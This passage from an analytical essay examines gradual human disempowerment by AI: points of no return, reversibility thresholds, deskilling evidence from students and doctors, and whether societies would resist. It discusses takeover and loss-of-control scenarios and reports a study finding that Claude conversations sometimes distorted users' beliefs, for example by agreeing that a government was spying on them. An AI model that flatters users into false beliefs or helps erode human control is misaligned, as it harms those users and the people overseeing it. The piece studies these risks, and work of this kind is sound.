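They chose the expected-value definition because potential isn't all or nothing. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves people only a slight chance of ever escaping. It would be strange to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, since people have every reason to prevent it. But if they did escape, it would be just as strange to say that they had permanently lost their potential. Under the expected-value definition, the takeover is a catastrophe because it destroys most of the expected value. If the chance of escape later vanishes too, that is a second catastrophe,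 so neither can be the single decisive moment of history.

Each catastrophe must still be an event, though, so a gradual loss may not count as one. Imagine that a civilisation hands control to AI in fifty steps, each of which removes 5% of the remaining expected value. By the end, less than 8% of the original value is left, but no step removed a large fraction, so no step was an existential catastrophe. Lowering the threshold to 5% doesn't solve the problem, because 250 steps of 1% have much the same effect.

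One could reply that the fifty steps make up a single event, as thousands of battles can make up one war. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, sets out a definition that allows for this, although she slightly prefers another. Under this definition, an existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if humanity's future loses a large fraction of its expected value over that period. Greaves suggests a "large fraction" might be 90%, but says 50% would also be reasonable.

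If each of the fifty steps takes a year, any 14 consecutive years include a catastrophe by the 50% standard, and any 45 consecutive years include one by the 90% standard. Historians could agree that a catastrophe had happened and exactly how much people lost each year, yet be unable to date the catastrophe to a particular year.

Expected value already reflects what is likely to happen, so a step in the example that was certain in advance would not reduce it. If the first step made the other 49 inevitable, nearly all of the loss would come at that step, which would then be a catastrophe by anyone's standard. The loss can be spread over all fifty steps only if people had a real chance to stop at each one and kept failing to take it. Kulveit and colleagues describe roughly this situation, in which companies and governments could hold back at any time but believe they would lose too much by doing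 so.

A decisive moment can also exist without most people being able to identify it. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that uses powerful AI to take over the world. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to win, but the AI has made the regime permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows. A defector could tell everyone else the date on which they lost, whereas with the fifty steps there is no such date, however much people learn.

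### When is it too late to act?

Kokotajlo arrived at the idea of a point of no return by thinking about careers. A plan that takes ten years to produce results is a bad way to reduce the risk from AI if it will be too late by then, and it may be too late well before any AI has political control.

In one scenario, a developer has a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to give it the right goals. Rivals will soon build and release AI of their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. The rivals' AI might take years to conquer the world, but nobody can prevent that any more.

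Another is closer to gradual disempowerment. Fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition to slowing them down or keeping them out of positions of power is too strong to overcome. People wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

In the remaining example, AI is good at little besides persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that there is no hope of getting governments or AI developers to take the risk seriously.

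In the last two cases, people could still switch the systems off if they agreed to. Recoverability depends on what would happen if people tried to regain control, so it might still be quite high. The point of no return has passed for a campaigner who would have to persuade the government, but perhaps not for the government itself.

### A falling ball and a net

The difference between the campaigner and the government suggests an objection to the whole idea of a point of no return, namely that such a point exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. Suppose someone drops a ball from a tower. The moment when it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on what could be used to stop it. A net that can hold the ball at speeds of up to 9.8 metres per second will catch it only during the first second of its fall, while a net that can hold it at twice that speed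 will catch it during the first two. It would therefore make no sense to work out the point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

The date of the point of no return depends heavily on which interventions count. If anything physically possible counts, the point never comes; Greaves points out that a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity even after extinction. If only what governments are willing to do today counts, the point may already have passed.

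Influence over the future depends on so many people and decisions that it would be surprising if it all disappeared at a single moment. A more detailed history would probably replace any single date with a long list of partial losses.

Kokotajlo can accept most of this. His definition already refers to particular people, since it is about the day when "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. He also measures their loss of influence against the influence they used to have, and allows that the loss could take several years and may already have begun.

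But it matters which year's influence people use for comparison. Suppose their influence falls by 5% a year, and they decide that it will be too late to recover once they have a tenth of what they have today. That gives them 45 years. If they repeat the calculation ten years later, using the influence they have by then, they will get 45 years again. They could keep getting the same answer until they had almost no influence left.

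The objection shows that the question "When will it be too late?" is incomplete, but not that the answer is a matter of opinion. Once someone has chosen a net, the last moment at which it can catch the ball is a fact. Similarly, the year in which a particular electricity company will lose the ability to return to manual operation within six months is a fact, though it may be hard to determine.

### An invented country with a hidden deadline

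Even when the intervention is completely specified, people may pass the point of no return without noticing. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose a country relies on AI to run its farms, power stations and hospitals. Its only plan for regaining control is to switch the AI off and then train people to do the work. At first, training would take two years, and the country could hold out for five using its stockpiles, old equipment and remaining experts. But each year, more of the people who could teach the work retire, so training takes 20% longer. The old equipment also wears out, so the time the country could hold out falls by 10% each year.

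| Years from the start | Years needed to rebuild | Years the country could hold out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The plan stops working when the two times are equal:

2 × 1.2^t = 5 × 0.9^t

Recovery becomes impossible after 3.2 years, when the time the country could survive without AI and the time it would need to get new workers ready are both about 3.6 years. Nothing visible happens then. The AI works as well as it did the month before, and a two-week power cut would be just as disruptive before that date as after it. A country that switched off its AI after three years would barely survive until its new workers were ready, while one that waited four years would fall about ten months short.

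This happens without feedback between the two trends, and neither speeds up or slows down when they cross. A point of no return can therefore be sharp even when nothing in the system has a threshold, as long as rescue works only while one quantity is larger than another.

The date is sensitive to the starting figures. If rebuilding takes one year at the start instead of two, the country has 5.6 years until that date, and if it takes four, it has 0.8. Officials would find it hard to tell these cases apart, because nobody has tried to rebuild everything at once.

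Suppose their best guess is two years, with about a one-in-six chance that it would take less than one year and the same chance that it would take more than four. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the plan's chance of working is 91% at the start, 53% after three years, 23% after five and 2% after eight. The country has an exact deadline, but the officials can't tell when it is, because they can only estimate a chance of success that keeps falling.

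They could still postpone the deadline without knowing when it was. If they kept training enough people to hold the rebuilding time at two years, the plan would work for 8.7 years. If they maintained the stockpiles and old equipment instead, it would work for only five.

If the AI doesn't resist, a better plan would be for the country to train people while the AI is still running and switch it off once they are ready. The country would never have to hold out without AI, so the crossing wouldn't matter. But somebody would have to pay for years of training in work that the AI already does.

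### Possible, but nobody would pay

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that eventually no institution would choose to make the sacrifices recovery requires. "Policy myopia" is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible problems. Money and experts go to the latest emergency, while people who work on long-term problems are constantly interrupted and eventually leave. The institution then relies more on AI, which further weakens its human expertise.

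Sahoo calls the end of this process the "reversibility threshold". Before it, an institution can rebuild its expertise in the normal way. After it, rebuilding is still possible, but would cost so much for so long that using AI always looks like the better choice. For example, a finance ministry might need $20 million a year for ten years to train forecasters as good as an AI that costs $1 million a year. The ministry could afford this, but every budget would have a better use for the money.

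In Sahoo's model, an institution that delegates everything to AI loses 8% of its human capacity a year, and another 9% if it doesn't use the capacity it has. At these rates, it reaches the threshold in 15 to 20 years. Faster rates of loss shorten this to 8 to 12 years, and slower ones extend it to 40 to 50. Sahoo concludes that there is certainly a threshold, though its timing is uncertain.

The model doesn't support that conclusion, because it assumes irreversibility. Its equation for human capacity has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can fall or stay the same but can't rise. The choice of threshold is also arbitrary within the model. Capacity that shrinks by 17% a year will eventually fall below any level, reaching 20% of the original after about nine years and 1% after 25.

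The rates of loss are not well supported either. One study Sahoo cites for the decay of unused skills is about verbal short-term memory and, according to its title, found no decay over time.

Sahoo also finds that US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. It did not return to its old level even though the economy had recovered by 2013. This fits the idea that institutions don't rebuild what they lose in a crisis. However, Sahoo describes the same decline as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right because the government spends trillions of dollars a year. The decline also doesn't show that the government was unable to restore the spending.

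The idea of a reversibility threshold is more useful than the model. Some writers make a similar distinction between a "hard" point of no return, after which AI systems could stop people from switching them off, and a "soft" one, after which people would no longer want to. But people can change their minds, so "no return" may be too strong for the soft version. Governments also don't always choose the cheapest option. Many subsidise farmers to grow food that they could import for less, partly so that the country could feed itself in a war. A government that valued independence from AI in the same way might cross back over Sahoo's threshold.

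People who remain unwilling to take back control can eventually become unable to. In the invented country, each year in which nobody pays for training makes rebuilding slower, and after 3.2 years the original plan no longer works. People could also become unable to agree on a change of course, as happens in a disempowerment spiral.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

Climate researchers study cases in which a system crosses a threshold but people can still save it, which they call overshoots. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) challenges the common assumption that an ice sheet or ocean current is bound to tip once the planet is warm enough for it to do so. Co-author Peter Cox told Mongabay that it is possible to overshoot a threshold without causing an abrupt and permanent change (*Reversing warming quickly could prevent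 worst climate change effects*, 2021).

The town with two stable levels of bus service shows why. Petrol becomes too cheap for the busy service to sustain itself, but passengers switch to cars gradually. Suppose the council then taxes petrol enough that the busy service can again settle at 700 passengers, provided it still has at least 650. If 660 people are still taking the bus, ridership climbs back to 700, but if only 640 are, it is below the basin boundary and the service shrinks to two buses a day.

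The town crossed the threshold when petrol became too cheap. Later, when the number of passengers fell below 650, the tax was no longer enough to save the service. This was the point of no return for the tax, but the town could still have recovered if the council had paid for frequent buses until people came back.

How long an overshoot can safely last depends on how far past the threshold it goes. Ritchie (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derives a simple rule for changes that are slow enough. The system escapes if

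peak overshoot × (time past the threshold)²

stays below a certain value, which depends on how the system behaves near the threshold. Suppose a system can just survive 20 years past its threshold with a peak of one unit. If people turn back sooner, so that it spends only ten years there, it can survive a peak of four units. If it spends 40 years there, a quarter of a unit is the most it can take. Delay is therefore expensive, because doubling the time reduces the safe peak by three quarters.

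Slow systems can stay past a tipping threshold for longer and still recover. The main example in Ritchie's *Navigating Rate-Induced Tipping and Overshoots in the Climate System* is the Atlantic circulation, a system of ocean currents that would take a long time to collapse. For the same reason, Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2024) argue that limiting the time the world spends above 1.5°C of warming would considerably reduce the risk of tipping, even if people can't avoid exceeding 1.5°C.

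One system can also push another into an overshoot. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) models a collapse of the Atlantic circulation that affects the Amazon rainforest. The Amazon never reaches its threshold if the link between them is weak, but with a stronger link it may cross the threshold for a while. Whether it then recovers depends partly on how long the disturbance lasts. Something similar might happen between professions. A three-year shortage of junior accountants might do auditing no lasting harm, but after a 30-year shortage there might be nobody left to train new auditors.

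When Ritchie adds random shocks to the mathematics, each overshoot has some probability of tipping the system instead of being definitely safe or definitely fatal, and the inverse-square rule describes which overshoots are equally risky. The longer a system stays past its threshold, the more likely a shock is to tip it. So even where a threshold is sharp, the chance of recovery can decline smoothly after people cross it.

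Steven Lade, another researcher, worried that people could misread the 2021 results as permission to do nothing about the climate for a century or more. Cox said in the same Mongabay article that there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change. Similarly, people who learn that society has crossed a threshold of dependence on AI shouldn't assume that it is too late to recover, but they may have much less time than they would like.

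In Lambiotte's model of AI adoption, people go back to working alone if a temporary boost is short enough, which looks like an overshoot. But the boost in the model ends by itself, while real AI systems are unlikely to get worse. People would have to turn back by using them less, and the time available would vary widely between jobs. An electricity company that stopped training grid operators might have 20 years before its last instructor retired. A software company whose programmers typically leave after two years would have to turn back much sooner.

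## Is dependence on AI building up, and can it be undone?

The time people have to reverse their reliance on AI depends on how fast their skills fade without practice and how fast those skills return. Researchers know a fair amount about the effects of relying on AI in the first ten minutes, less about the first few months, and very little about how skills recover.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates two effects. One is how much worse people do at the moment AI becomes unavailable. The other is how earlier use of AI affects what people can later do without it, compared with practising some other way.

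Suppose an accountant scores 90% on a test with AI and 70% without it, while a colleague who trained without AI scores 75%. If the accountant loses access to the AI, their score drops 20 points immediately, much as it would if they lost a calculator. Only the five-point gap with the colleague could be a result of having used AI. Even that gap may not mean the accountant lost skill, because they may have scored 65% before using AI.

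### Students who practised with AI

The best-known experiment took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 students over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. The researchers assigned each class to practise with textbooks only, with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, or with a version of GPT-4 that had the teachers' solutions and gave hints instead of answers.

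On the practice problems, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that never had AI. The difference was about five points out of 100, because the group without AI averaged only 32. Students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as that group.

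Bastani and colleagues think the students used the chatbot as a crutch. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the chatbot answered correctly only about half the time. These students didn't think they had learned any less than the other students.

These students failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they had. The 17% is an average over exams that each came straight after practice, so it doesn't show a loss building up from session to session. Park and colleagues, who used the result to calibrate their threshold model, treat it as a decline after four sessions. They also say the students who got hints had "recovered fully", but those students had no loss to recover from. The experiment didn't test whether the others caught up later.

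A much shorter exposure can have a similar effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people, each lasting about 15 minutes. In the largest, people who had shown they could solve an easy fraction problem worked through harder ones, either alone or with GPT-5. The AI group then lost access without warning and solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. The gap was wider in a reading test, where the AI group scored 76% and the others 89%. The AI group also skipped 8% of the reading questions, compared with 1% for the others.

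People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the AI group had probably missed some practice and become less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers start to find unaided work slow and tiring, which makes them turn to AI again. This kind of feedback can create a threshold, but the experiments didn't test for it, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

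How people use AI seems to matter a lot. In the same fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Some students learn more with AI. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam. The tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Students who could use the tutor whenever they liked did better than those who had to read on their own first, the opposite of what the Turkish results would suggest. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making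 AI Tutoring Productive*, tested students again after a delay. The most encouraging results came from AI built into a program that required students to master each exercise, but the gains were only marginally significant.

With results this mixed, there is probably no single rate at which using AI erodes skill, although the models of delegation need one.

The longest study is less reassuring. Trattner reports that Strömberg and colleagues used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. Those who took up AI got higher homework marks but lower marks in closed-book exams, and later did worse in entrance examinations, which suggests that the harm can last beyond a single lesson. But the students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so the researchers had to assume that without it they would have progressed like the students who hadn't started yet.

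### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

Studies of students can't show whether experts lose skills they already have. The best evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years of experience, at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The centres used the AI on some days and not others, so the researchers could see how the doctors did without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after, a drop of about a fifth.

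The drop may reflect a change in patients rather than a loss of skill. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on how people work with AI, adds that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to explain if they had become worse at finding adenomas.

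Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, a lower share than before they had it. Either they had become worse at finding adenomas, with or without AI, or the later patients had fewer to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happened when the AI was taken away, which the Polish study did not do. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with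 the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after using the AI as before. The less experienced ones did better with it and seemed to keep some of the gain afterward, but this remaining gain almost vanished once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors who had found polyps least often at the start did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

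Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. Their trial can't show this. It didn't measure how well the doctors could work without AI during the second phase, so it is unclear whether they had lost any skill.

The trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss either. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' final rate could be from about 23% to 31%, and a rate at the bottom of that range would mean a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

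There is little other evidence on doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better without it than conventionally trained doctors, but the study included only six doctors.

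Experts who have lost a skill through disuse can practise it again. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this the most straightforward remedy in principle, and adds that such losses are easy to see because people do worse on tests they used to pass. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier results for comparison and needs to be taught by someone who has it. A profession could therefore recover fairly easily in the first few years, while its members are only out of practice, but with much more difficulty after they retire.

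Earlier technologies have had mixed effects on people's skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that airline pilots who relied on automation mostly kept their manual flying skills but got worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, which are the skills a crew needs to take back control. According to Park and colleagues, people who used satellite navigation more had larger declines in spatial memory. But reviews of dozens of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. Generative AI may affect skills differently because it can also do the thinking that calculators left to their users, though the evidence for this is still weak.

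### Giving up judgement in conversation

People can lose a skill without losing control. A sailor who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars still decides where to go. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to explain why losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. It becomes disempowering when people need the skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on it.

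They looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model classified the conversations so that people didn't have to read them. The most common severe problem was a risk that the AI would distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that the government was spying on them. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

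The risk was much higher when people asked about their own lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Some people repeatedly asked AI to write romantic messages, including emojis and instructions on when to send them, and seemed to send them word for word. A few later regretted it because the messages didn't sound like them.

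Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

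This is closer to a loss of control than the colonoscopy results are, but it concerns individuals' control over their own lives and doesn't show that society can no longer change course. The study couldn't test whether people regained their independence, because privacy restrictions limited it to single conversations.

The problem seems to be growing. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models caused the increase. The steeper rise after May isn't necessarily a threshold, since a change in which users rate their conversations could produce the same curve.

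Users also gave these conversations better ratings than average. This offers some support for the assumption in Oberman's model of an AI adviser that people who rely on an AI approve of it more. But it is only a correlation, and people may just like being agreed with.

### How much have institutions handed over?

Figures on AI use show how quickly habits change, but they are a poor measure of dependence, because an institution can use AI for nearly everything and still be able to manage without it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed the same group in three waves. The share who treated AI as a tool for "regular works" rose from 19.0% to 65.2%, and by the third wave 74.0% consulted it on difficult problems.

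The study presents its results as evidence that people are losing skills, partly because participants weren't very confident that they could solve complex problems or check the AI's answers to them. But low confidence doesn't show a loss of skill. Someone may be right to feel unsure about a hard problem, and may have felt the same before using AI.

Software makes up a large part of what people delegate to AI, at about 40% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined. British members of parliament also appear to use AI to help write their speeches. This reliance is fairly easy to undo, because an MP who stops using AI can write the next speech unaided, though perhaps more slowly.

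Employers can adopt AI widely and still keep people who could do the work without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, which found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or working hours in eleven AI-exposed occupations after two years. If the same people were still working the same hours, their employers still had staff who could take the work back from AI. However, the study is from 2025, and AI has become much more capable since.

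Governments often try to keep control by requiring a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. The same review describes a 2022 survey of 41 such policies, which concluded that people largely can't do the oversight required. The policies can make matters worse by creating a false sense of security.

An experiment with mammograms shows one way people can become dependent on AI. Radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when they got wrong suggestions from what they believed was an AI. More experienced radiologists resisted better, but not completely. The radiologists had let the AI make the decision, but they presumably still knew how to read a mammogram, so they could probably have taken the decision back the same afternoon by switching the AI off.

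If the results are right, the Polish doctors lost some of their skill but kept control of the procedure. Institutions may often lose control before they lose skill, and at that stage the loss is still easy to reverse. If staff follow the AI for long enough, they may lose the skill as well, and then switching the AI off will no longer be enough to regain control.

### What happens when AI is switched off?

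The colonoscopy studies were also small tests of whether institutions could cope without AI. The Polish centres worked without it on some days, the Norwegian clinics eventually stopped using it, and patients still got their colonoscopies. This worked because the clinics had kept all their doctors, so the studies are little evidence of how a clinic that has used AI to halve its staff would cope.

People can also misjudge how much they depend on AI. In another experiment described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 16 experienced programmers worked on software they knew well, using early-2025 AI tools for only some tasks. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. An outage would therefore not have slowed them down, although they would have expected it to. The tools have changed too much for the result to apply to programmers today, but the opposite, more dangerous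 mistake is still possible. An organisation might believe it could manage without AI and find out during an emergency that it couldn't.

Ordinary computer failures give some idea of what such an emergency would be like. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some airport staff wrote boarding passes by hand. Most organisations had their computers working again within days.

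A failure like that shows whether people can improvise for a short time and roughly how long they could manage without AI. It doesn't show how long they would need to train replacements, and the invented country's deadline depended on both lengths of time. To measure the training time, an institution would have to train a new crew from scratch while the AI was still doing the work.

### Why no study can tell a threshold from a slope

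None of these studies can show whether skill declines gradually or collapses at some threshold. Most compare people at only two points, with and without earlier use of AI, and two points are consistent with a steady decline, a decline that levels off or a sudden drop. If AI caused the Polish doctors' detection rate to fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the rate might then have stayed at 22% for the next ten years or dropped to 10% by the following summer.

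Differences between individual doctors could help show whether there is a threshold. If there were one, some doctors' detection rates might fall sharply while others stayed the same, whereas a gradual decline might affect nearly everyone a little. But the Polish doctors averaged only 42 colonoscopies each before the AI arrived and 34 without it afterwards. With so few, chance alone would typically move a doctor's detection rate by about ten points, which is more than the whole effect. In Norway, six doctors did worse after the AI than before, five did better and two stayed about the same, which could easily be chance too.

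A larger trial of the same kind would have the same problem, because the researchers would still decide when the doctors have AI. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a threshold appears only if people adjust how much they delegate. A trial that switches AI on and off by schedule could therefore find a gradual, reversible decline even if the same doctors would become unable to work without AI if they decided for themselves how much to use it.

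*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes closer to the right design. People solving logic puzzles could ask an AI for help, and the researchers randomly varied the penalty for asking. In a final phase without AI, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers were probably more likely to ask, so the researchers modeled each person's initial ability. But the experiment measured only short-term changes in skill, and dependence may take much longer to develop.

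In a longer version, researchers could test directly for a threshold by making AI cheaper over several months and then slowly raising the price. If people's use of AI and their unaided skill retraced the same path as the price rose, the decline would be gradual and reversible. If people kept paying for AI at prices that had once put them off, that would be hysteresis, as in the models of AI adoption. The experiment would also need a comparison group willing to work without AI for months, and such volunteers may become hard to find.

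## Would societies notice and turn back in time?

People who think they are becoming too dependent on AI can strike, sue, protest or vote for someone who promises to limit it. The models of delegation leave out all of these responses. Some critics say the best-known accounts of gradual loss leave out most of them too, and so make a long, quiet decline look more likely than it is.

### Where are the protesters?

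In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that makes the risk worse. He finds none that would slow the process down, such as layoffs that provoke strikes and make employers more cautious.

Jedlička blames technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. But people have often refused to adapt. In 1811 and 1812, the English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines to protest power looms, and in the 1830s rioters smashed threshing machines.

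People also act on what they believe a technology is doing, whether or not they are right. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if the real cause was bad management.

Resistance and regulation would also differ between countries. Jedlička thinks the European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States because it protects workers more, while China's government has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. A global loss of control would have to happen under all of these systems. If one large country kept its human experts, it might later help others train theirs.

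The criticism is a little unfair. In Kasirzadeh's example of government surveillance, citizens do resist, but the government responds with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest, and expect governments with powerful AI to stop it before it starts. Both accounts therefore include opposition, and the disagreement is about whether it would fail. The Luddite revolt gives Jedlička little support here, because the power looms stayed, and he accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

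### A revolt against something that hasn't happened yet

The "technological singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI becomes so advanced that it transforms the world. Jedlička's "social singularity" is an abrupt change in society that happens because people expect the technological one, and react strongly enough to redirect how others develop, use or govern AI. An ordinary protest or a delayed regulation doesn't count as one.

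Suppose voters become convinced that AI will take most jobs within five years, and elect a government that closes half the country's data centres. Five years later most people still have jobs because voters acted on the prediction.

The reaction could also backfire. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or their autonomy. If the authorities suppressed a revolt, they might delay change for decades or set a society's course permanently. A failed social singularity could then be the point of no return, and its date would be clear.

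The idea has a serious weakness as a forecast because the definition of a social singularity depends on the effects of the reaction, so nobody can tell whether one is under way until it has changed something. Jedlička admits that its timing is hard to predict and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, by which point it might be too late.

### Does slow adoption leave enough time?

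The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more reassuring. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. Someone has to turn each new capability into a product, and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from it. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics, partly because owners had to redesign their factories around it.

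Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now old. They also expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. One tool for predicting sepsis, for example, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Slow adoption gives people time to react. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. Public backlash severely held back nuclear power in many countries, which makes it a better example of resistance than the Luddites.

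Narayanan and Kapoor would use the time to build resilience, so that society can limit the damage from AI whatever form it takes. They reply to Kasirzadeh that accumulating harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

Slow adoption doesn't contradict gradual disempowerment, which is also slow. Twenty years is plenty of time for a country to turn back, but only if it is training grid operators.

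The examples also involve harms that are easy to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast transport with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people know which company to blame, and its reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still argue about what social media feeds do to people, and regulators have been slow to act. A gradual loss of control would probably be more like social media, because officials could stop understanding their ministry's forecasts without any single event that would prompt an inquiry.

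Narayanan later weakened the argument further by writing, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but the exception is still large, given that AI is already speeding up research at AI companies.

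In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments' efforts on resilience to cyberattacks and biological weapons have been "underwhelming". Resilience requires passing laws, finding money and sharing information across many agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor think the US government does badly. A government that neglects these threats will probably do even less about a loss of influence that nobody can see.

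### Why people might not be able to stop it

Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment could undermine the usual ways societies correct course. Citizens can question a human official, but an AI system's reasoning may be too complex for them to follow, and reviewers may need more AI to check it. Protests also lose force as governments depend less on people's cooperation.

Prosperity could hide gradual disempowerment, since people may get richer every year even as they lose relative power. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether a society that has already become worse at judging what is true could recognise the problem, let alone agree on what to do.

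Limits on AI also become harder to keep as AI becomes more useful. A bank may accept a rule that a human must approve every loan if the rule costs it $1 million a year. If the cost rises to $500 million, the bank has a strong incentive to hire one person to approve every loan without reviewing it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

Resistance is likely to work best early, when people have the most leverage but the least reason to resist. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand protection from AI, and the studios could not easily do without them. The same strike would cost the studios much less once AI could write the scripts. The outcome may depend on whether something alarms people early enough. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers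 were.

### Why the US Navy went back to the stars

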